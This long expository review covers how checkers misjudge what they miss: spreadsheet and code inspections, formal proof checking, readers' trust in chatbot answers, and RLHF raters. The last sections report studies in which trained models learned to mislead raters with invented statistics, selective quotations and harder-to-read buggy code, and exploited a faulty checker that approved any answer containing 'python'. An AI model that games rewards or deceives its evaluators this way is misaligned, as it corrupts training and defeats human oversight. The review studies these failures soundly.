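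Nobody asked these students how sure they were or how many faults they thought they had missed, so we can't tell whether they were overconfident. A person can describe a sensible procedure honestly, carry it out badly and still have doubts about the result.

Selden and Selden say that mathematicians, unlike the students, can check such arguments reliably and agree remarkably well about them. They base this claim on their own experience and list the extent of the agreement as a question for research. Weber (2008) notes that studies have found both mathematics majors and mathematics teachers unable to tell valid proofs from invalid ones, and stresses that teachers need this skill to give students feedback.

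### Spreadsheets

Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii has spent decades studying errors in spreadsheets, where one wrong formula can change the final figure without making anything look odd. In his main inspection experiment, reported in *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), he planted eight errors in a spreadsheet and had 60 students inspect it, first alone and then in groups of three. Individuals found 63% of the errors and groups found 83%. When the groups met, they found no new errors and only pooled what their members had already found. One group left out an error that a member had caught.

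If each student had a 63% chance of catching any given error, independently of the others, three students together would have caught 1 − 0.37³, or 95%. They caught only 83%, so members of a group must have tended to miss the same errors. For the same reason, an editor whose three reviewers all find no errors has less reassurance than if the reviewers missed errors independently.

Panko also reports that the students were overconfident when they inspected the spreadsheet alone. This is direct evidence that checkers can misjudge what they have missed, although the students were inexperienced and inspected only one spreadsheet.

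Errors that people make by accident are no easier to find than planted ones. In *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (2010), people inspected spreadsheets containing 97 accidental errors and found 54 (56%). The experimenters told them only that a spreadsheet might or might not be correct. The result doesn't show whether people knew how much they had missed.

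People may do even worse with their own work. In Panko's *Hitting the Wall* (1996), 72 students each built a spreadsheet to price a wall, a task that most of them rated as fairly easy. Twenty-seven of the spreadsheets contained errors. Nineteen of the students who had made errors later rechecked their spreadsheets after 20 minutes of instruction in checking, and only three found and corrected their errors. In other researchers' experiments, people had found about half of the errors planted in someone else's spreadsheet. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the students had already missed their errors once. The most common error was forgetting that each crew had two workers, and a student who misread the task this way may well repeat the misreading when rechecking.

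### Warning people that they will make mistakes

The clearest figures on confidence come from people who estimated the chance that a spreadsheet they had just built contained an error. They were judging their own work rather than an inspection, but anyone who decides that a document needs no further checking makes a similar judgment.

*Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2008) reports two experiments. In the first, 80 students built a two-year income forecast for a company. Those who worked alone estimated, on average, an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. Students in groups of three estimated 13%, and 27% of the groups had made an error. The groups were less overconfident mainly because they made fewer errors. After one class had seen the results, Panko asked who thought they were in the small minority that had got it right. Well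 over half of the students who had worked alone raised their hands.

In the second experiment, 55 students built two spreadsheets each. Before starting, about half read that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. The table averages the two tasks.

| | No warning (27 students) | Warning (28 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of an error, before building | 37% | 56% |
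| Estimated chance of an error, after building | 31% | 43% |
| Spreadsheets that contained an error | 69% | 57% |

Students who had read the warning were less confident than those who had not, although the difference after building was not quite significant. Their estimates were about 14 points too low, compared with 38 points for the other students. Roughly half of this improvement came from lower confidence and half from fewer errors.

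The reduction in errors is less certain. Panko emphasizes that the share of students with two correct spreadsheets more than tripled, from 7% to 25%, but those figures represent two students out of 27 compared with seven out of 28, and an exact test gives p = .14. *Are We Overconfident in Our Understanding of Overconfidence?*, a later paper by Panko, describes the reduction as minimal. It also reports that Goo tried feedback in a 2002 dissertation, which reduced overconfidence somewhat but had no reliable effect on errors.

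Both groups became more confident while they worked. Panko suggests that people catch some mistakes as they go along and conclude that they are good at catching them. In a ship-handling simulation, officers who came dangerously close to another vessel and steered clear also became more confident in their skill. If this explanation is right, a reviewer who has marked many errors may feel more certain of having found them all, even though the marks could equally mean that the document is full of errors.

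### Why long documents make the problem worse

Even a very low rate of error adds up over a long document. If each of N cells has a chance e of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is wrong is

E = 1 − (1 − e)^N.

Panko asked students in the warning experiment for the chance of an error in a single cell, and they said 12.5% on average. One task needed 42 cells and the other 25. At that error rate, the formula gives a 99.6% chance of at least one error in the larger spreadsheet and a 96.5% chance in the smaller one. The students' estimates for whole spreadsheets were far lower. They seem to have answered each question separately, without using one answer to work out the other. Their estimate for a single cell was also much too high, since students in similar experiments made errors in only about 1% to 6% of cells.

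A report can be treated in roughly the same way. If it makes 300 factual claims and each has a 1% chance of being wrong after checking, the chance that it contains at least one error is 95%. A checker could therefore be justified in trusting each claim but not in stating that the whole report has no errors.

Reithel and colleagues showed people spreadsheets that were short or long, and neatly or poorly formatted. According to Panko, people were modestly confident in three of the four kinds and much more confident in the long, neat one, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. Panko thinks that people faced with the hard question of whether all the formulas are right may answer an easier one instead. If so, neat formatting would work like the large type that made people expect to remember words better.

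### Software inspectors who estimated well

Detection rates for program code are no better than for spreadsheets. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) describes an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono in which individuals found 23% of planted errors and teams of three found 44%. In industry, teams of three to eight people typically find 60% to 80% of the errors in a section of code, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). These figures do not show whether the inspectors knew how much they had missed.

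In *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections* (1999), El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich asked 30 professional engineers at Bosch Telecom in Germany to estimate what percentage of the defects they had found after inspecting a piece of code. Each engineer used a checklist of 27 questions. The three pieces of code came from a working system, were 375 to 666 lines long and had 8 to 11 known defects each.

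An estimate of this kind implies a total. An engineer who has found 15 defects and believes that this is 75% of them must think that there were 20, of which five remain. The researchers compared the implied total with the real one:

relative error = (implied total − real total) / real total.

The median relative error was zero, so the engineers as a group were neither overconfident nor underconfident. The middle half of the errors lay between −.25 and .21. At those two values, an engineer who had found 50% of the defects would have believed they had found 67% and 41%, respectively. About a quarter of the engineers therefore overestimated their share by a third or more, so the zero median doesn't mean that any one engineer's estimate was reliable. More experienced engineers were not reliably better at estimating.

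This is still a much better result than Panko's. It also agrees with earlier work by Selby, which El Emam and colleagues cite. In that work, code readers estimated what share of the faults they had found, and their estimates correlated at .79 with the real share.

The wording of the question may be part of the reason. Asking "What percentage did you find?" implies that some defects remain, whereas a person asked whether a document is correct can just say yes. The Bosch engineers were also professionals judging an inspection they had just finished, while most of Panko's figures come from students judging something they had made. No experiment has tested these differences separately, so it isn't clear which of them matters.

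The engineers also had a useful cue in the number of defects they had found. The three pieces of code had similar numbers of defects, so an engineer who found six had probably found a larger share than one who found three. Documents in ordinary work vary much more, so a checker who finds three errors in a report can't tell from that number whether the report was good or the checking was poor. El Emam and colleagues similarly point out that when companies judge an inspection by comparing the number of defects found with past averages, the method works only if inspections vary more in quality than documents do.

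The actual number of defects is also slightly uncertain. When an engineer reported a genuine defect that was not on the researchers' list, the researchers added it. If there were defects that nobody noticed, the engineers found a smaller share of the total than the reported share.

El Emam and colleagues recommend using these estimates to decide whether to inspect code again. They found that decisions based on the estimates were almost never worse than the usual practice of never reinspecting, and were much better when the quality standard was strict. But they did not compare the estimates with always reinspecting, which would also have done much better under a strict standard, because never reinspecting is then nearly always the wrong decision.

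If checkers have found an estimated 75% of the defects, a manager has reason not to sign off, because about a quarter probably remain and the estimate doesn't show where they are.

### Estimating the misses from two checkers' lists

Software engineers estimate missed errors using a method borrowed from biologists, who use it to count animals. A biologist catches some animals, marks and releases them, and later sees how many animals in a second catch are marked. When two people check a document separately, the errors they both find correspond to the marked animals in the second catch.

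Suppose that Ana finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, and that six are on both lists. Ben found half of Ana's 12 errors, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors. His 10 would then be half of a total of 20. In general,

estimated total = (errors Ana found × errors Ben found) / errors both found.

Together they found 16 different errors, so about four remain. Nobody had to say how confident they felt.

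The method assumes that Ben is no more likely to catch the errors Ana caught than the ones she missed. Panko's results with groups suggest that this is often false, because some errors are hard for everyone to find. If two checkers find the same easy errors and miss the same hard ones, their lists will overlap heavily and the formula will give a total that is too low, so it is safer to treat the result as a minimum.

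### Letting a computer check the proof

A computer can check some kinds of work without estimating anything, but this depends on how exactly someone has stated what the work should do. *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* reports that two programs designed to find spreadsheet errors, tested on the same 97 accidental errors that people had searched for, caught about one in 200. The programs also tended to do badly on the same kinds of errors as people. A formula that leaves out the second worker on a crew is still a valid formula, so a program can't detect the mistake unless someone has given it information about the crew.

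Mathematics is different because a theorem states exactly what its proof must establish. By 2003, as Selden and Selden noted, mathematicians had translated a large collection of proofs into Mizar, a formal language, and verified them by machine. Many mathematicians now use a similar language, Lean. The author writes the theorem and its proof in the language, and a program checks that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The program would reject the students' argument that goes straight from n² = 3x to "3 divides n", because nothing in the argument justifies that step. It can find a gap late in a long proof as easily as one near the start.

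This matters more now that AI systems produce proofs faster than people can read them. Suppose a company posts 500 mathematics manuscripts written by an AI system and withdraws three of them the next day because of an error. Readers then know that at least three manuscripts were wrong, but not how many of the others contain errors. Even if half of the manuscripts come with proofs that a computer can check, people still have to check the other 250.

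Even when a computer has checked the proof, a person must still read the theorem as stated in the formal language. If someone mistakenly enters the converse of the students' theorem (if n is a multiple of 3, then so is n²), the program will accept a correct proof of it and cannot detect that the author meant something else. Six of the eight students failed to spot this same mistake at first.

The reader also has to check the definitions, because a familiar word or symbol may have an unexpected meaning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in the natural numbers, which have no negatives. A theorem that uses subtraction may therefore mean something different from what its author intended. Lean also lets an author add axioms or leave a step unproved, so someone must check the list of assumptions the proof depends on. The reader then has to compare the formal theorem with the manuscript's claim,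 which may be broader.

For the theorem about multiples of 3, all of this takes a minute or two. A theorem in a new area of research may depend on dozens of unfamiliar definitions, and a specialist can take much longer to decide whether they capture the intended idea. The specialist no longer has to check each step of the proof, but still has to judge whether they have understood what it proves.

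## Longer answers from a language model and the confidence of their readers

A proof checker can't verify most of what AI systems write. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug or a tenancy agreement gets an answer and a few sentences supporting it, and has to decide from those sentences whether to believe it. The chatbot runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to write answers one likely word at a time.

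Judging whether an answer is true is different from judging whether one has understood it. A student rating how well they understood a chapter on volcanoes usually assumes the chapter is true, and someone can follow every step of a false explanation. But readers may rely on the same features of a text, such as its length, for both judgments.

### Readers' confidence and the model's

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how well people can judge a model's answers from its explanations. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 each answered 350 multiple-choice exam questions on subjects including high school physics and world history. GPT-4o mini answered 336 trivia questions in a few words each.

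A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the researchers used these probabilities to measure the model's confidence. For an exam question, they took the probability the model assigned to the letter it chose. For a trivia question, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability it assigned to "true". Chatbot users don't normally see these figures.

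In the first experiment, 122 people each saw 40 questions with the model's answer and ordinary explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then compared these estimates with the model's own probabilities in two ways.

The first is the calibration gap, which concerns absolute accuracy. The researchers grouped answers by how much confidence people had in them. For each group, they took the difference between average confidence and the share of correct answers, then averaged these differences, giving larger groups more weight. Suppose someone gives ten answers a 90% chance of being correct and ten others a 60% chance, and six of the first ten and five of the second are correct. The differences are 30 and 10 points, so the calibration error is .20. The calibration gap is people's calibration error minus the model's.

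The other is the discrimination gap, which concerns relative accuracy. It is the model's AUC minus people's. The AUC is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right one had the higher confidence. It averages .5 for someone who guesses and is 1 for someone who always ranks the right answer higher. The last column of the table comes from a second experiment, described below.

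| Measure and model | Model's probabilities | People, ordinary explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | .104 | .264 | .150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | .154 | .291 | .225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o mini | .141 | .165 | .111 |
| AUC, GPT-3.5 | .751 | .589 | .694 |
| AUC, PaLM 2 | .746 | .602 | .652 |
| AUC, GPT-4o mini | .781 | .593 | .689 |

With ordinary explanations, people ranked about 60% of the pairs correctly, close to the 62% typical of readers ranking texts by how well they have understood them. Ranking by the models' probabilities was correct for 75% to 78% of the pairs, so the probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from the explanations.

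People's calibration errors came mainly from overconfidence on the exam questions. Some of that overconfidence may come from how the researchers chose the questions. They wanted a wide range of model confidence, so they included more hard questions than a user would normally ask. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual performance would look badly overconfident. The selection can't explain the result for PaLM 2, whose accuracy was about the same on the selected questions (50%) as on the full set (51%), and it doesn't affect the discrimination gap.

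### Nine explanations of the same answer

For the second experiment, the researchers had the models write nine versions of each answer. Each version said that the model was "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and gave a long explanation, a short one or none. The median length was 64 to 115 words for the long explanations and 24 to 34 for the short ones, depending on the model, and nine words for the versions without an explanation. Another 179 people judged the answers, and each person saw only one version for any question.

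The model's wording strongly affected people's confidence in its answers. They were less confident when it wrote that it was not sure, and most confident when it wrote that it was sure. They also trusted answers with long explanations more than answers with short explanations, and trusted bare statements least. Yet the longer explanations did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was .54 with long explanations and .57 with bare statements, and the statistical test favored no difference by about four to one.

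Both figures are low partly because the researchers assigned the wording without regard to whether the answer was right. Many of the long explanations therefore gave invented reasons for doubt. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together, and GPT-3.5 correctly answered "velocity". When told to be unsure, it wrote that the carts might be moving in different directions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that length raises confidence, but weaker evidence about whether longer explanations help when the model writes them without such instructions. The first experiment is more relevant to that question, and its ordinary explanations helped only a little.

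### Why length is persuasive

Steyvers and colleagues think that people read the explanations shallowly and used their length as a cue. They cite a similar result in which readers found longer reviews of scientific papers more persuasive, even though the longer reviews contained no more information.

Trusting a longer answer more is often a sensible shortcut with human writers. Someone who doesn't know why two carts share a velocity will usually have little to say about it, so a full explanation is some evidence of knowledge. But a language model can write 100 fluent words in support of any answer, including a wrong one. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that models also tend to justify whatever answer they have already given, and that training on people's preferences may have favored long, convincing explanations.

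Length could also affect how well readers think they have understood a text, though for different reasons. A longer explanation contains more sentences that the reader can follow and leaves more details to remember. In the 1982 study where students searched for contradictions, those who missed one were more confident when two sound paragraphs came before it. On the cue-utilization account, length would be a good cue only if longer texts were more reliable or readers understood them better. A longer answer sometimes fills a gap in a reader's understanding, but, like a larger spreadsheet, it also has more places for an error.

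### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

The researchers next asked what would happen if a model wrote "I am not sure" only when its confidence was low. They reanalyzed the second experiment, keeping only the judgments in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, they kept "not sure" for probabilities up to .65, "somewhat sure" for those between .65 and .75, and "sure" for anything higher.

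Matched wording closed between a third and two thirds of the discrimination gap, as the table shows. It also reduced people's calibration error for every model, and their error for GPT-4o mini fell below the model's own. Another experiment with 81 people and more varied wording gave similar results for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2.

The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried, people's AUC for GPT-3.5 was .649, compared with .589 with ordinary explanations. That gain is only a little over half as large as the gain with the best cutoffs.

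Matched wording helped people know which answers to doubt, but it did not help them find better ones, because they lacked the knowledge to correct the model. In the exam experiments, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

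All three models are now out of date. Current models answer far more exam questions correctly, so a reader who trusts every answer will be misled less often. But matching an answer's wording to the model's confidence works only if that confidence is a good guide to accuracy, and in newer models it still isn't always. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that commercial models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, gave more nuanced estimates of their confidence.

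A model's confidence also depends on whose answer it is judging. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers presented as their own with their confidence in answers presented as the user's. The models were worse calibrated on answers presented as their own because their confidence in those answers was inflated.

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports a more complete failure on one narrow task. In five of six leading models, stated confidence either gave no information about whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when the answer was wrong. Steyvers and colleagues used internal probabilities, which earlier work had found more accurate than asking a model how sure it is. A chatbot that just adds "I'm fairly sure" to its answers may therefore help its readers much less than the table suggests.

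### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A reader who can't judge an answer from its explanation might do better with links to sources. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight two-choice questions each, with answers from an invented AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Some came with a one-paragraph explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The researchers generated the material with the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity. The last two columns average the results for right and wrong answers.

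| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence (1 to 7) | People's own accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67% | 78% | 4.7 | 45% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% | 5.4 | 48% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% | 5.5 | 53% |
| Both | 80% | 77% | 5.7 | 52% |

People agreed with wrong answers so often because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answer whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them more likely to accept right answers and less likely to accept wrong ones.

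Whether explanations, sources or both work best depends on how often the system is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and people had responded in the same way, they would have answered about 72% of the questions correctly with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 74% with both. When a system is usually right, readers who accept its answers more readily answer more questions correctly, even if they have become no better at spotting its mistakes.

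Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, yet having sources raised confidence about as much as having an explanation did. Opening a source seemed to help. When Theta was wrong, people who had clicked answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't use them. Those who clicked had chosen to, so they may have been more careful in other ways. Most of their answers in these cases were still wrong, although the sources were real and mostly accurate.

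Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million and the continent's as about 430 million. People accepted wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. They also rated the contradictory explanations as fairly good justifications, averaging 5.1 out of 7.

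Some readers clearly noticed the contradictions, and 19 mentioned them afterwards. But there were only three such explanations, so the difference could come from the particular questions. Glenberg and colleagues told their students in 1982 to look for contradictions, but nobody told these readers to do so, and a reader who wants a quick answer may stop paying attention after the first word.

### Simplified texts and summaries

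In the studies so far, people judged whether an answer was true. Other researchers have measured whether AI-written text improves understanding, and it sometimes does. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini models to rewrite 31 difficult texts in simpler language while keeping as much content as possible. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to different versions and asked two multiple-choice questions about each text. To avoid tailoring the questions to the simplified texts, the researchers wrote them from the originals without seeing the simplified versions.

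Readers of the simplified versions answered 48.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 44.3% for readers of the originals. The improvement was largest for biomedical articles, at 14.6 percentage points, and was between 3.5 and 5.5 points for finance, computing and aerospace, and law. The overall improvement was about the same when people could no longer see the text.

Readers' confidence in their answers rose along with their scores, by 0.24 on a five-point scale, so at least part of the increase was justified. Scores and confidence were measured on scales too different to show whether confidence rose more than it should have. However, confidence also rose for biology and for literature and philosophy, where the researchers list no improvement in scores. If the six subject areas counted equally, the overall average implies that scores in those two fell by about 2 points. In these subjects,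 easier reading seems to have raised confidence without improving accuracy.

In another survey, *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad*, Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues (2025) cite work by Çelik and others in which students understood material better after ChatGPT had simplified it. But they also warn that language models tend to overgeneralize from their sources.

Summaries carry a greater risk than simplification because they leave things out. In *Differential effects of GPT-based tools on comprehension of standardized passages* (Etkin, Etkin and colleagues, 2025), 195 people aged 18 to 22 read five passages from a college admissions test, one without help and four with different AI tools. One tool replaced the passage with a summary. After each passage, participants answered ten questions without being able to look back.

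The researchers concluded that AI tools help weaker readers and harm stronger ones. Readers who scored below the median on the passage without help rose from 45% to 55% with a summary, while the others fell from 83% to 67%. But they used the same ten-question score both to sort the readers and as the baseline. Readers who were lucky on that passage would probably do worse on the next one, and unlucky readers better, whether or not they used a tool.

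Sorting people by their earlier SAT or ACT scores avoids this problem. On this evidence, summaries didn't help any group. With summaries, high scorers' results fell from 77% to 68%, a reliable drop. Results also fell from 66% to 62% for low scorers and from 62% to 57% for people who had taken neither test, though these differences could be due to chance. The overall averages were 69% without help and 62% with a summary. Readers did better with a chatbot that asked them questions about the full passage, averaging about 71%.

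Participants rated how effective each tool seemed but did not predict their own scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the summaries made them overconfident. The summaries could easily have done so, because a reader may understand every sentence of a summary and have no way of noticing what it omits.

### Study guides and practice

In Klopukh's (2026) *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, 273 students read six passages and predicted their test scores. They then reread the passages, went over them with a study guide written by ChatGPT, or used a version of the guide with blanks to fill in. Afterwards they predicted their scores again and took the test.

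The three groups got similar scores. Average overconfidence rose from 5 to 11 percentage points among students who reread the passages and from 8 to 15 among those with the ordinary guide, but stayed at 6 among those who filled in blanks. Relative accuracy after studying was also somewhat better in that last group, although the evidence was weak.

Rereading increased overconfidence about as much as the ordinary AI-written guide did, so AI authorship was probably not the main cause. Both groups saw familiar material again without having to answer anything. Filling in blanks gave students some sense of what they didn't know, much as answering a question does.

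Kreijkes, Kewenig and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM Use and Note-Taking On Reading Comprehension and Memory*, found that taking notes helped secondary school students understand and remember what they read over the long term. They concluded that language models may help more with initial understanding and with getting students interested.

### Judging one's own work with AI

People who solve a problem with a language model have to judge a result that is only partly their own. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to answer 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about 13 on average, three points more than a comparison population that had worked without AI, but they thought they had scored about 17.

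A second study, with 452 people, added a group that did not use AI, and it paid participants for judging their own scores accurately. The pattern of results was the same. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident but judged their scores less accurately.

Without AI, the weakest performers on such tests usually overestimate themselves the most, a pattern known as the Dunning-Kruger effect. It disappeared when people used ChatGPT, but this may be weak evidence of how well anyone judges their own performance. If most people submit the answers ChatGPT gives them, their scores depend less on their own ability, and a low score no longer indicates that someone is poor at logic.

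According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, most participants rarely wrote more than one prompt per problem, and often pasted in the question and accepted the answer. The experiment made this easy, because it required at least one prompt and provided a button for copying the problem.

*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) suggests why people then misjudge themselves. The quality of someone's work is a fair guide to their ability when they work without AI. But a beginner using AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, so its quality reveals much less about what the beginner understands.

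AI doesn't always make self-assessment worse, however. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners were overconfident with or without access to language models, but those with access were better calibrated. Above 40% reported confidence, they scored higher than equally confident people without access. The models may just have raised their scores, which by itself changes how closely confidence matches performance.

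Fernandes suggests that an AI system could ask users to explain their reasoning further. Someone who had only pasted in a logic problem would probably struggle to say why the answer follows, and would have a reason to look at it again before submitting it.

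## Raters with a few minutes to grade a model's answers and programs

AI companies train models on raters' verdicts, so a rater who accepts a wrong answer can affect everyone who later uses the model, whereas the same mistake by a chatbot user often affects only that user.

The best-known way of training a language model on people's judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Raters judge a sample of the model's outputs, either marking each one right or wrong or choosing the better of two. Training needs far more judgments than people can supply, so engineers use the raters' judgments to train a second program, the reward model, to predict how a rater would judge any output. They then adjust the language model so that its outputs score higher with the reward model. If raters tend to approve a certain kind of wrong answer, the reward model will tend to score it highly,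 and the language model will learn to produce more of it.

### What a false approval is worth to the model

Suppose that raters wrongly reject a share a of correct outputs and wrongly approve a share b of wrong ones, and that an approval earns the model one point. A correct output then earns 1 − a points on average and a wrong one earns b, so being right is worth

(1 − a) − b = 1 − a − b.

With perfect raters, a correct output earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, a difference of 1. If raters reject 20% of correct outputs and approve 30% of wrong ones, a correct output earns .8 on average and a wrong one .3, so the difference falls to .5. Gupta and Joshi (2026) use the same formula in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatically computed rewards. If the difference is zero, the verdicts give no information about which outputs are right. If it is negative,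 wrong outputs earn more than right ones, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that training then makes the model worse.

A model that is right with probability p scores p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b on average. It can raise this average by being right more often or by getting more of its wrong outputs approved. The table starts with the numbers above and a model that is right half of the time.

| Change in the model | Correct outputs | Wrong outputs approved | Average reward |
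|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 30% | .55 |
| Right more often | 70% | 30% | .65 |
| More convincing when wrong | 50% | 50% | .65 |

Both improvements give the same average reward. The second also weakens the incentive to make the first, because the average reward for a right output is now only .3 higher than for a wrong one. Becoming more convincing raises the reward more on hard tasks, because more of the model's outputs are wrong. If the model is right only 20% of the time, raising the false approval rate by ten points adds .08 to the average reward, while raising accuracy by ten points adds .05.

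### Errors a model can learn to cause

A model can raise b only if raters' mistakes depend on something it can control. Random mistakes mostly slow training down. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so that a right answer earned on average only .2 more than a wrong one. The model still improved from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. Another model failed with only 30% reversed, so models differ in how many reversed rewards they can tolerate. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a model's best score on programming tests was .892 when the checker's error rate was 5% for each kind of error, and .869 when it was 30%.

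Systematic mistakes can do much more damage. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal sums with a deliberately faulty automatic checker. In one version, the checker approved any answer containing the word "python". The model learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number, and its true accuracy fell almost to zero. This could happen even when the checker approved very few wrong answers at the start, because the model learned to produce the kind that was approved. Systematic wrongful rejections were less harmful. When the checker rejected correct answers in a certain format, the model stopped using that format and eventually did about as well as with an accurate checker.

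However, approving wrong programs during training doesn't always make a model worse at other tasks. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak tests that let some wrong programs through raised the training reward by 8.37 points, and close to half of the undeserved reward went to programs with real bugs. But the model did about as well on separate tasks as one trained with stricter tests.

These experiments used programs as checkers. People tend to trust long, assertive answers, so their mistakes are probably more like the faulty checker's than random errors.

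### Judging answers and programs before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2025) tested whether training makes a model's wrong outputs harder for people to catch in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In their reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The raters were 35 people experienced in reading and question answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

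In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem. They could run it on their own test cases. In both tasks, raters judged outputs the model produced before and after training, without knowing which were which.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar questions and the other on chatbot users' general preferences between answers. They had too few human verdicts to train a reward model for programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

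| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs approved, before → after | All verdicts that were wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar questions | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

False approvals rose by 24.1 percentage points in the first row and 18.3 in the last. Raters approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs overall, but the share that were correct barely changed.

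The figures for all verdicts give a rough estimate of how much more often raters accepted right answers than wrong ones. About half of the model's answers on the reading task were correct, so 1 − a − b is roughly 1 minus twice the share of wrong verdicts. For the first row, it falls from .14 to −.17. If a company had trained the model further on these raters' verdicts, wrong answers would have received slightly more reward than right ones.

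Raters put in at least as much effort after the model was trained as before. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both versions of the model. On the programming task, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the reading raters and for nine of the ten programmers, so the result didn't come from a few gullible people.

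### What made the wrong outputs convincing

Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often had obvious flaws. In one case, it began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were more consistent and their logical mistakes were subtler. Both versions made up evidence, but raters often found the earlier version's evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. The later version supported a wrong answer about the economics of academic publishing with invented statistics, and one rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. It also picked real quotations that seemed to support its wrong answers, so checking them against the passage didn't always help.

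Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers assume by default that they understand. If so, an argument without contradictions gives them no reason to stop. The argument may still be false, and they have to read the passage to find out.

The programs changed in a similar way, with fewer separate, named parts and more complicated logic, so raters found them harder to follow and relied on running tests. Wrong programs from before training typically failed a rater's first test, but some from after training passed all three to five of the rater's tests. One of these passed only 27% of the full set of tests for its problem. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but its mistake was easy to see. The later programs also had fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

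### How sure the raters were

Wen and colleagues asked raters for the probability that an output was correct (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) and counted anything above 50% as approval. After the model was trained, raters on the reading task more often gave wrong answers 100%. On programs, most of the additional false approvals were at 75%. The researchers suggest that the programmers knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

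The way raters were paid makes their confidence ratings hard to interpret. Reading raters earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 otherwise, whatever confidence they reported. Programmers who reported full confidence earned $9 if they were right and $1 if they were wrong, while those who reported 75% earned $4 or $2. A programmer with a 60% chance of being right could therefore expect $5.80 for claiming certainty and only $3.20 for claiming 75%. Wen and colleagues warn against treating the ratings as true probabilities. Programmers still often chose 75% despite the lower expected pay, which suggests they had real doubts.

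The published results mostly cover raters' confidence in wrong outputs, so they don't show how well confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones. Many raters were confident but mistaken, and their confidence did little to keep them from being misled by the more convincing outputs.

### Errors in the training setup

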